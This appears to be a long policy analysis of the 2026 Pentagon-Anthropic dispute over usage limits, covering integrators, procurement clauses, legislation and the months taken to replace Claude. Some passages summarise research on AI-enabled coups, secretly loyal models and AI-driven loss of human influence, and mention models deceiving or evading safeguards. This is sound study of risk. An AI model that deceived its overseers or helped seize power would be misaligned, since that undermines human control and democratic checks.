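Competition between suppliers may also protect the companies. Karp warned in March that the government would end up nationalising Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away office jobs and also refused to help the military (Fortune, 2026). A government has more reason to take over a company, or force it to supply, when there is no substitute for its product. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic while the military still relied on Claude for classified work. If another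 model had been ready, the Pentagon could have bought that one instead.

### Does the dependence move to the integrator?

Palantir is also a private company, and its part of the system stays in place when the model changes. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," Karp said in March. To replace Palantir in Maven, the department would have to rebuild or transfer everything except the model, including an interface that tens of thousands of people have learned to use. The switching cost s in the earlier calculation would be far larger for the integrator than for a developer.

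Swapping models moves some of the government's dependence to the integrator. The Pentagon relies less on any one developer, but every model it can reach through Palantir's platform makes the platform more useful and harder to leave.

Palantir's leaders want the military to have wide freedom to use AI, so for now the risk is mainly commercial, such as higher prices. Other leaders might use the company's leverage differently. If an integrator adopted the kind of limits Karp proposes for domestic agencies, it could enforce them on every model on its platform. Few public commitments would apply to the integrator. Several large AI companies signed a White House pledge on internal controls and outside audits in September 2026, but Palantir did not. Sankar told CBS News that the pledge was for companies that make models, and that Palantir already had its own constraints.

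The memo's order on replaceable components could reduce this dependence if the department enforces it against Palantir. But the order is most obviously useful for connecting other companies' tools to Maven, which is much easier than replacing Maven. The department could also run more platforms itself, as it does with GenAI.mil.

Toh and Mullins also want the government to depend less on its suppliers. Whereas Michael wants it to be able to choose freely among companies, they want it to own and understand enough of its technology to keep the use of force under democratic control. During the Second World War, they write, government planners dictated how industry produced weapons. From the end of the 1970s, officials increasingly outsourced that work and lost the ability to do it themselves. The defence industry then consolidated, and costs did not fall as promised. They consider AI the latest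 example. The military mostly rents its AI, Palantir owns the Maven platform, and officials have limited means to oversee the data and algorithms that guide life-and-death decisions.

Toh and Mullins's remedy begins with the government rebuilding its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee the data systems that models draw on for battlefield intelligence. The government would still buy commercial technology, but it would have to accept some inefficiency and high initial costs. Unlike a wider choice of models, this would address the dependence on Palantir. It would not necessarily make misuse less likely, because a government that runs its own platform has one fewer outside company that might refuse its requests. Much would depend on whether public expertise also brought better oversight, as Toh and Mullins hope.

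### Who decides what is lawful

The main objection to this view is that an "any lawful use" term lets the government decide, at least at first, what the law allows, and a government that can replace any supplier can drop one that objects to its interpretation.

On surveillance, Stratechery cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the National Security Agency, which showed that the agency could be "aggressive and creative in its interpretations" of the law. The essay even suggests that telephone companies should have resisted then, as Anthropic did later. Gaps in existing law would also let an agency do a great deal of surveillance without any creative interpretation.

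For autonomous weapons, Michael pointed to regulations that the department had issued over many years, but the department can change these without asking Congress. In his memo, Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy and set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memo did not explicitly withdraw the older preference for "meaningful human control". Commanders could therefore interpret that preference in different ways, or ignore it.

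Defenders of the view can reply that courts can overrule officials, Congress can change the law and voters can remove the president, but nobody outside a company can appeal against its usage policy. Anthropic's experience gives this reply some support. In August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), although Anthropic lost its other case. Officials do not always welcome such checks. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities as Anthropic sues Trump* reported that after Lin's March order, Michael accused her of trying to upend the president's role as commander in chief.

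The reply is weaker for the two uses Anthropic refused. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue. A person whose movements an agency has pieced together on a classified network may never find out, and a court cannot undo a strike. Defenders could answer that this calls for stronger oversight by Congress and the courts, not for a company's veto. They could add that Anthropic could not have provided that oversight well, because it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

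## The case for limits set by developers and held in common

An "any lawful use" term protects people only as far as the law does. Defenders of developers' limits think AI has made some dangerous uses practical before lawmakers could respond, and that a developer should keep its model out of those uses in the meantime. Because a platform can replace one developer's model with another's, their argument implies that developers should share the same limits.

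### What Amodei thinks the law allows

Amodei gave his reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". His main example was the detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a full picture of someone's life, and do this for millions of people. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said this kind of analysis "actually isn't illegal" and "was just never useful before the era of AI".

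If an analyst needed, say, ten hours to turn purchased records into a profile of one person, a million profiles would take ten million hours, or a year's work for about 5,000 analysts. Hardly any agency could spare that many, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid mass profiling. Once a model can do most of the work, the labor required no longer prevents it, and on Amodei's reading the law doesn't either.

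Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's top spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He and Amodei were probably talking about different things. A promise not to break the law does not cover purchased data, because buying and analysing it is legal. The Pentagon told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei replied that one draft had appeared to meet his terms but contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which would have let officials set the limits aside.

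He was less absolute about weapons. Fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, but current models were too unreliable for them, and the Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve them. In the CBS interview he also raised the concern that one person or a small group could control an army of 10 million drones, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no".

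### The people who could refuse

Earlier research on AI and political power also raised Amodei's question about who can say no. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Elections are the visible reason, but governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

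According to the paper, the police, the intelligence services and the military restrain a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to these forces or the population they come from, the forces may overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. AI that does their work would weaken both restraints.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to a sudden seizure of power. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and a coup today requires persuading some of those people to take part. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them. Nobody would have to plan this from the start. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head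 of state, without a clear rule about which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the similar danger of a dictator using automated soldiers and police to put down uprisings.

The surveillance example shows how much protection a large staff can give. If each of the 5,000 analysts has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing or telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is above 99%. With a few dozen people running a model instead, the chance would be about 3%.

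People are an unreliable safeguard. The surveillance programmes that Snowden exposed had run for years with the help of many employees who kept quiet, and a government can choose staff for their loyalty. The argument requires only that human refusal has sometimes stopped or exposed an abuse, and that a government would be more dangerous without it.

The coup scenarios Forethought published in April 2025 also depend on AI far more advanced than what existed then, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Combining purchased records for surveillance does not require such advances, so the argument supports a limit on surveillance sooner than one on robot armies.

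### How much a refusing model would restore

If a model does the work that officials once did, a model that declines some orders could replace part of the check those officials provided. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their published descriptions of how models should behave and in their terms for government contracts. It would also have autonomous military systems refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. It concedes that people may not trust AI with such judgements, and that a leader could use AI to write justifications that get the systems to comply.

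A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in a position to refuse, rather than relying on the model's judgement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends human control by arguing that it was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. The paper proposes that each country insist that its adversaries also keep humans in control. This would partly answer Karp's worry about China, Russia and Iran, but only if each side could check what the others had built.

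Even a perfectly trained model would restore only some of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. It could decline an order, but it has no family or neighbours whose treatment the government must consider. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the wider loss of human influence.

Copies of one model also tend to refuse or comply together, unlike people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that systems built on humans are less likely to fail all at once. If 5,000 analysts receive an improper order, some may refuse while the rest carry on, but 5,000 copies of a model would nearly all refuse or nearly all comply. A well-placed limit could therefore stop the whole operation, but the customer could remove every refusal by changing one setting.

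### Why one developer is not enough

On a model-agnostic platform, a single developer's limit restores the check only while the customer has no other capable model. As in the earlier calculation, one supplier without the limit is enough to remove the check.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same pressure across society, where decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI eventually lose their place to those who don't. A developer that turns down government work on principle is in a similar position if its rivals accept the work, because it loses the contract without preventing the use.

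While the Pentagon argued with Anthropic, it was also discussing classified work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. An official acknowledged in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the other three. A senior administration official said one company had already accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and a source identified it as xAI. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, Axios reported, but each was deciding without knowing what the others would do.

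A common standard would address this by setting minimum limits on use that every participating developer would require as a condition of sale. Developers could still compete on price, quality and everything else. A customer that replaced Claude with GPT or Gemini would still face those limits, so the platform would no longer weaken them, at least among participating companies.

### The employees' letter

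Employees of Google and OpenAI made this argument in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", as Anthropic's deadline approached. They wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

The letter's signatories asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the signatories wanted the leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

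By the afternoon of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half had signed anonymously. By 10 March the total was nearly 900 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, so the signatories were a small share of its staff, although many of the others do not work on AI. The Decoder reported that, in a separate letter, more than 100 of Google's AI employees asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits on Gemini.

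The letter was a request for joint refusal in one negotiation, and it included no permanent rules or means of enforcing them. It was addressed to only two companies. Even if both had fully complied, the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI.

Its reasoning works best for a company that wants to keep a limit but fears being the only one to do so. Such a company gains from learning that its rivals feel the same way. A company that would rather have the contract has no reason to hold back when it learns this, and could even see that it can win business its rivals would refuse.

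Agreeing on limits in general terms may not be enough either. On 27 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI reached its own deal, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected, as Nolan reported. A common standard would need common wording, because companies that name the same limits can still sign different contracts.

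### Who chose these companies?

The objection that nobody elected Amodei applies even more strongly to a group of companies acting together. Common Dreams quotes Parnell's promise that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in those decisions and that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The distinction is clear for surveillance of a whole population but less clear for autonomous weapons, since a rule about a whole class of weapon can determine what a commander may do during an attack.

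In his own defence, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic could choose what to sell and that the government could "use another contractor" if it disliked the terms. He wrote in his statement that choosing suppliers was the Pentagon's prerogative. This is a good defence for one company, but a common standard would weaken it. If every capable developer kept the limit, the government would have no other capable supplier, and the developers together would have the veto that Amodei said Anthropic did not have.

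Defenders of a common standard therefore need another answer, and one is that companies would set limits only until elected representatives acted. Amodei said that setting these rules was Congress's job in the long run and that an argument between a company and the Pentagon was "not tenable" as a permanent arrangement. His interviewer asked what would happen if the technology kept moving faster than the law, which could make the temporary arrangement permanent. Amodei answered that there was "only catching up once", because the issues were few. That may be too optimistic, since more capable models could raise new issues as quickly as Congress settled the old ones.

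Another answer compares developers to the officials whose work their models would do. Soldiers and analysts are unelected, yet democracies benefit when some of them refuse to take part in an abuse. The comparison is strongest for illegal orders, but Amodei's main example was legal, and an official who refuses lawful work usually has to accept a transfer or leave the job. By the same standard, a developer may decline to take part and the government may replace it, but the developer has no obvious right to stop its replacement from doing the work. A joint refusal by developers could stop the work, so defenders of such a refusal have to show that the uses would damage elections, courts or a free press, on which the government's authority depends.

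### Power in a few firms

A common standard meant to prevent the concentration of power might increase it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. If companies with that much of the market can agree to deny the government one use, they could try to deny it others, or demand lighter regulation in return for access to their models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a government which depends on advanced AI for critical operations could lose political power to the companies that control the AI, even if nobody intends that.

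Forethought shares this concern. It counts AI company leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and fears that they could train models to be secretly loyal to them. Among other remedies, it proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's wish for replaceable models therefore has some support from researchers who also want models to refuse dangerous orders.

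Under a narrow common standard, the government could still use several suppliers. It could drop a developer whose model it distrusted, and the replacement would have the same two limits. The standard would only let developers decline specified work, so they would gain no new ability to direct the government. But the meetings and trust needed to agree on two limits would also make it easier to agree on a third. Keeping the list short and public, and letting outsiders challenge any addition, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

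### A refusal that the customer can get around

Suppose developers never agree on a common standard. One company's refusal may still delay the use, alert the public or leave evidence behind.

Amodei told CBS News that military officers expected the loss of Claude to set them back "six months, 12 months, maybe longer". He had an interest in a high figure, and the officers were anonymous. Such a delay would give courts, journalists or Congress time to act, but it would also interrupt work that nobody objects to. If the government already has a second approved model and moves only the disputed task, there may be no delay.

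A public refusal can tell people what the government has asked for. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 led to the employees' letter, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over her company's deal. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, later filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, though the brief was about the harm of punishing the company. The dispute concerned contract terms, and Amodei said he had no evidence that the military had tried either forbidden use. Sources gave Axios conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's work to know.

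An earlier refusal by Google had mixed results. After employees protested in 2018, the company declined to renew its work analysing drone footage for Project Maven, the programme from which Maven Smart System grew. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to Nolan, and in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. The refusal may still have made companies more cautious, since Axios reported in 2026 that developers negotiating with the Pentagon might fear a similar employee revolt.

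A model's refusal inside a government system leaves less evidence for outsiders to find than a person's refusal does. If an analyst declines an order, colleagues may hear about it and the analyst can later testify. A model's refusal produces, at most, a log that the integrator or the agency controls. An inspector or a judge could use that log only after learning that it exists and getting access to it.

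Getting around a common standard would take more effort than changing a setting. An agency would have to find a developer outside the agreement or retrain an open-weight model to do the job. Either course would probably require money, contracts and specialists, some of whom might refuse the work or disclose it.

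## The case for leaving the limits to legislation

Even if developers adopted a common standard, it would still consist of terms in private contracts. A company could drop those terms, and the government could avoid them by buying elsewhere. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts are the wrong place to settle how the military may use AI, whichever side writes them. She calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and wants Congress and the courts to decide instead.

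Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took a similar view the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. According to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), he wants Congress to set limits on military AI in statute and the Pentagon to state a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

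### What a contract leaves open

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see its full wording.

The starting terms also depend on how an agency buys the model, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the supplier's standard terms, including the usage policy. When it orders through the GSA's Schedule, a set of agreements the GSA has already negotiated, it gets the GSA's terms and can change little in them. An agency can also negotiate its own terms, but this takes longer. Two agencies could therefore use the same model under different limits for reasons unrelated to surveillance or weapons.

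The Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transaction" agreements, which the government uses for research, prototypes and some production. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, which supplies standard clauses and a framework for disputes. The parties have to negotiate those terms themselves, so an agency can secure broad rights or a developer can write in restrictions.

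Suppose a developer's contract bans mass surveillance, but an agency uses the developer's model to profile a million Americans. By the time the developer finds out, the agency already has the profiles. Under an ordinary contract, the developer could bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, but it would typically have to keep supplying the model while the claim was pending. If it won, perhaps years later, it would usually get money. The Act does not cover "other transactions", so under one of those agreements the developer would have only the remedies it had negotiated.

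The developer could also terminate the contract, if its terms allowed that. But termination would stop the permitted uses along with the forbidden one, and it could not undo what the agency had already done. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply it suggests that a developer may not be free to end the contract.

An integrator spreads the rights across several contracts, which complicates this further. Claude reached Maven under Palantir's contracts, not under Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman warns that a developer's direct agreement may not determine how the military uses its model in the field. If the profiling happened on Palantir's platform, Anthropic might have a claim only against Palantir, and would have to rely on Palantir to confront its own customer.

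Tillipman thinks a safety stack may protect people better than contract terms, because a filter can block a use as it happens. That works only if the developer runs the filter and the government cannot order it removed.

She also worries that the fast commercial routes that make it hard for a developer to enforce limits make it just as hard for agencies to secure audit rights or protection against lock-in. *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that the Pentagon is losing the procurement staff who would have to make these judgements.

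### Why a statute would cover every model

Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from combining purchased records into profiles of Americans without a warrant. The law would apply to the agency and to the act of profiling, so it wouldn't matter which model did the work. An official who switched the task from Claude to Grok, an open-weight model, or the agency's own software would still break the law.

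The law would also change what an "any lawful use" term allows. Profiling without a warrant would no longer be lawful, so every contract with that term would exclude it, including contracts with developers that had never asked for a limit. Developers would not need leverage to get this result. The Pentagon could still have every supplier on the same terms, as Michael wanted, and elected representatives would have set the limit.

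Congress has restricted the government's choice of technology before. The defence authorisation act for 2019 effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei, and the act for 2026 bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). An inspector can look for banned products in a list of installed software. A ban on profiling would be harder to enforce, because the same model on the same platform might translate documents one hour and build profiles the next.

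A statute can cover every model the government uses only if it binds the government, because a law that bound only developers would miss any model the government built itself. So far, much of what the executive branch has written restricts suppliers more than it restricts officials.

### The draft procurement clause

In March 2026 the GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required anyone to retrain a model. A developer would probably have had to remove a filter outside the model that blocked lawful surveillance, but could have kept a refusal trained into the model itself.

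The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms from the contractor or the model's developer. It would also have made the prime contractor, which signs with the government, responsible for the developer's compliance. An integrator in that position would have had a reason to choose the model least likely to refuse. The two sides could still have agreed to different licence terms for a particular order, so a developer with enough leverage might have kept a limit.

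This draft limited suppliers and added almost nothing to the legal limits on how officials could use AI. Industry objected, and the GSA published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, not every lawful purpose. The firm's summary does not mention the ban on refusals. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause would still override a supplier's conflicting terms.

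The revised draft limits both sides, since an agency could not use the model for work outside the contract. But it does not forbid any particular kind of work, so the licence would cover profiling Americans from purchased data if that were the contract's stated purpose.

The new version deals with integrators much more directly. It sets separate flow-down terms for companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it for a particular use or deliver the finished product. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that these terms would reach companies that have not signed the main government contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that a model's provider may not know it is supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), a trade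 association for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

The GSA does not appear to have issued a final version of the proposed clause. It took comments until 3 August and said in its Federal Register notice (2026) that it might then adopt the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, begin formal rulemaking, or both.

### The June 2026 memorandum

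The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. It limits both the government and its suppliers, but the limits on suppliers are more specific.

The memorandum forbids the government to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It still permits surveillance that is both lawful and authorised, which seems to include Amodei's main example, the analysis of purchased records. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a president can replace it at any time, just as it replaced an earlier memorandum. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential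 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement could rule out a safety stack that lets a developer block military requests. It could also apply to Palantir, because it covers any commercial entity and an integrator can disable a model as easily as its developer can. The memorandum does not specify whether a refusal that a model learned in training counts as preventing use.

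As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. The order covers subcontractors, so a developer could not avoid it by selling through an integrator. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year and must report it to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

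Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets this as an order to end any AI programme with unauthorised corporate provisions. The text is narrower, since it requires repeated conduct. A developer that asked for a limit once and was refused might not be covered. But agencies would decide what counts as a pattern, so a cautious developer might avoid asking at all.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It gave national-security agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

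### Congress and the defence bill for 2027

Congress has not banned any autonomous weapons, and has mostly limited the Pentagon by requiring it to report on them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can waive parts of it. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the department must tell congressional committees about a waiver within 30 days, including its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. An earlier act requires a briefing whenever the department changes the directive.

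According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate drafts of the act for 2027 would go further. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The update would have to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends it. The Senate draft sets more detailed minimum requirements. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not directly address waivers.

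Both drafts would bind the government, so their rules would apply whichever model a weapon used. They might still permit what Anthropic refused. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that the directive's standard does not require manual control of the weapon. A person could assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates on its own. Putting that standard into law would make the current policy harder to change, but it would not ban fully autonomous weapons.

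None of the provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe would restrict domestic surveillance, which is an important gap for anyone who wants legislation to replace developers' limits.

Other parts of the legislation have different aims. Section titles in the House Armed Services Committee's text refer to a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, published on govinfo, lists worrying behaviour that models might show unprompted, such as deception and evasion of safeguards. The list does not cover what an official might ask a model to do.

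The House committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In late November the two chambers were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the text and the dispute over defence spending together. If they don't agree on a text before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will lapse. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to oversee Pentagon contracts closely.

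### Slow laws and secret uses

Critics of this view can point to how long legislation takes to have an effect. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to create a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then.

Those deadlines are for technical assessments, which go out of date as models change. A ban on a use can last much longer. A law against profiling Americans from purchased data would have made sense for the first version of Claude on classified networks and would still make sense for a far better model. Congress also passes a defence authorisation act every year, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress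 to review them.

Contracts could fill part of the gap until then. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that governments should write legal requirements into their tenders, before engineers have made design choices that are expensive to reverse. Every company that wants the contract would have to meet them, so no company would lose business by being the only one with a limit. She calls this an interim measure and agrees that only regulation can set durable, uniform standards. The approach also depends on the government wanting to limit itself, and one that insists on "any lawful use" is unlikely to ask suppliers for a ban on lawful surveillance.

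Secrecy is a harder problem, because Congress cannot enforce a rule if it never learns that an agency has broken it. The assessments due in 2028 cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so they could miss a powerful surveillance tool that a few dozen analysts use. Information from companies may also become harder to get. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that in November Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests.

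Congress can learn about classified work in ways a developer cannot, such as demanding reports with classified annexes and calling officials to testify. A platform like Palantir's tracks the use of every model that runs on it, so Congress could also require the integrator to keep those records and open them to cleared inspectors. The inspectors would see more than any one developer could, but they would not see work done outside the platform.

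The executive branch would interpret a new law before anyone else did, just as it does an "any lawful use" contract term, so Tillipman's criticism of contracts applies to some extent to statutes too. She criticises OpenAI's revised agreement for forbidding only "intentional" domestic surveillance, which might not cover information about Americans that a model produces as a by-product of another task. A statute with the same word would have the same weakness. More precise wording would help. For example, a law requiring a warrant before any agency built a profile from purchased records would leave officials much less to interpret, and a court could apply it without deciding what anyone had intended.

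Congress might also debate mass profiling and decide to allow it. People who want legislation to settle the matter would have to accept that result or try to change it at the next election. Contractors often restrict how the government uses their products, so a developer could still decline the work unless Congress took away that choice too.

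## How hard was it to replace Claude at the Pentagon?

Until Congress acts, a developer that refuses to allow a government use of its model has leverage only if the government would struggle without that model. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the best available test of that difficulty. The switch took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than the Pentagon had allowed.

### From the February order to the October statement

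Officials were considering a break with Anthropic by 15 February, when a senior administration official described the possibility in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Twelve days later, on 27 February, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services for the military over to another provider, as Judson, Wingrove and Eastland reported in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace a tool that its analysts were using in a war.

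The Pentagon had few alternatives ready. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), xAI had become the second company approved for classified settings only in the week of the ban. OpenAI's new agreement did not by itself put a working model into Maven.

On 4 March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* gave the first account of what the work would involve. Two people familiar with Maven said it used many prompts and workflows built with "Anthropic's Claude code". This may mean Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software written with that tool could keep running after Claude was removed, but workflows that send questions to Claude would stop. One of the two people said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, so at least some of the software probably depended on Claude directly.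 Reuters could not find out how long the rebuilding would take.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cited CBS News as reporting that the military used Claude in operations against Iran after Trump's order. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, which had Claude built in, ranked targets for the campaign in real time. On 12 March, Karp confirmed that Claude was still in use, and AllMind AI's *Palantir* summarised his remark for investors.

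Five days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving the Iran operations off Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was already working to install another model. By Stanley's estimate, the Iran operations could not start switching until mid-April, seven weeks after the order.

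Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis that sets out options for Congress, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. On 8 June, more than halfway through the six months, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

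If the tests in June included Maven, and Michael was right in September that the Maven work had moved "months ago", Maven probably changed models in June or early July. The BBC's sources contradict him, saying Maven used Claude until shortly before the Pentagon's October statement. TVN24, citing the same BBC report, adds that staff were still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and that it was also supporting operations against Iran.

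Both accounts could be right if Palantir had changed the model behind most of Maven's workflows but left a few on Claude. Or Michael may have been describing the official plan, while the BBC's sources described what people at particular commands were doing. Records of which model answered each request would settle the question. Palantir's platform tracks usage, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published those records.

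### Five weeks late

Hegseth's six-month period ended on 27 August. The separate order from the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days, which would have ended on 30 August if counted from the formal determination on 3 March.

The Pentagon confirmed the end of use on a Monday in October. It was probably the 5th, because the BBC placed two White House meetings between Trump and Amodei in the week before, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* dates a dinner between them to September. That would be 36 days after the 30 August deadline, an overrun of a fifth of the time allowed, or 43 days if the Monday was the 12th. Michael's figures also put the change past its deadline, because on 10 September about a tenth of the classified work had still to be moved.

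The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon was late. Technical problems may have caused the delay, but commanders also had good reason not to change software during a campaign. Court rulings may also have made the deadline seem less urgent, since Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic in March and set aside one of the designations three days before the 180-day deadline.

Because of these other causes, seven months is a poor estimate of how long the technical work needed. Engineers might have finished much sooner in peacetime, or if Hegseth had given them three months instead of six. Amodei said military officers expected a setback to their work of six to twelve months or more. Seven months is within that range, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the Pentagon kept Claude for most or all of the time it needed to bring in the replacements.

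### Minutes to install, months to replace

A source close to Palantir said installing a new model is simple, and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, did not dispute that. Scientific American reported that the slow part is disconnecting the old model from each system and getting the new one approved. Kahn said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

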